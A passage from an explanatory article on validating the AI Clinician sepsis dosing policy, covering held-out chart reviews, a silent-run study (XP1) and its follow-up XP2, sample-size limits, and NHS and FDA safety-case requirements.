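4. Use reviewers who did not take part in the repair, preferably from other hospitals.
5. Run the old charts again as a separate check that the known errors have not returned, and leave them out of the new error rate.

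Once developers change the policy in response to the reserved charts, those charts can no longer serve as a fresh test, so developers need another set to test the next version.

*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes a planned Clinician Turing Test in which each clinician would read nine cases, each randomly assigned a plan from either the AI system or actual care. An audit could randomly assign the old policy, the corrected policy and recorded care to cases in the same way. If reviewers then objected less to the corrected policy, easier patients could not explain the difference.

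### The silent run

After a fresh chart review, developers can run the policy on live patient data without showing its advice to the treating clinicians. This silent run, also called shadow mode, tests the policy on current patients under working conditions, where the system has to wait for laboratory results. It also reveals missing data, delays and crashes.

The AI Clinician's developers planned such a study, known as XP1 (NCT05287477), at two NHS trusts in London. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* limits eligibility to adults with likely or confirmed sepsis who spend more than 24 hours in intensive care. The study excludes elective surgical patients and anyone not receiving full active care, two groups that a survival-based dosing policy suits poorly. It could not exclude someone like the man with lung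 cancer, because the decision to give him comfort care came much later.

Senior intensive care doctors evaluate the AI Clinician's recommendations. Each doctor writes down a fluid rate and a vasopressor dose, sees the AI's doses, and then states a dose again. They also rate the AI's dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The planned outcomes are the median difference between the AI's doses and the doctors', the share of recommendations in each rating category, the availability of patient data, and technical faults.

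Recording the doctor's plan before showing the AI's advice makes it possible to measure how much the advice changes the plan. Jia and colleagues used the same order in their workflow. But a difference between the AI's dose and one doctor's dose is hard to interpret unless we know how much doctors differ from each other. In their 2025 simulation with a mannequin, Festor and colleagues found that prescriptions varied widely even when doctors had identical information. A silent run should therefore have at least two evaluators for some patients.

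XP1's target enrolment is 15. If that means 15 patients, and reviewers find no serious error in one decision from each, the true error rate could still be as high as 18 percent. According to the registration, the AI Clinician might lower mortality by 10 percent in relative terms, far less than its estimated value implied. A randomised trial would need about 3,500 patients in each group to detect a fall from 30 to 27 percent. A silent run of any size cannot detect an effect on mortality, because every patient still receives usual care.

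A follow-up study, XP2 (NCT05748301), was to put the system on bedside computers in four intensive care units across the same two trusts. According to its registration, reproduced in Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, XP1 had shown batches of patient data to off-duty doctors. Those doctors could not examine the patients, so XP1 was closer to a chart review of recent patients than to a bedside test. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* (2023) lists a planned enrolment of 64 and completion in June 2023, but lists the study's status as unknown. As of October 2026, the team does not appear to have published results from XP1, which is still registered as recruiting.

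Developers also need a safety case for regulators before doctors act on the advice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In England, two NHS clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require one for health software. An audit can supply much of the evidence if it records each hazard, the charts that revealed it, the correction and the result on fresh charts. Jia and colleagues recommend a pilot or silent run before a clinical trial as part of building the case.

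They also warned in 2021 that these standards assumed conventionally written software and suited machine learning poorly. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was considering a process for updating models already in use. A year later, Festor, Jia and colleagues linked their hazard rules to the FDA's proposed "total product life cycle" approach, which follows a system from development through use. Developers would have to check these accounts against the requirements now in force. Whatever the current requirements are, a silent run does not test a version corrected afterward, so developers have to show which of the earlier results still apply.
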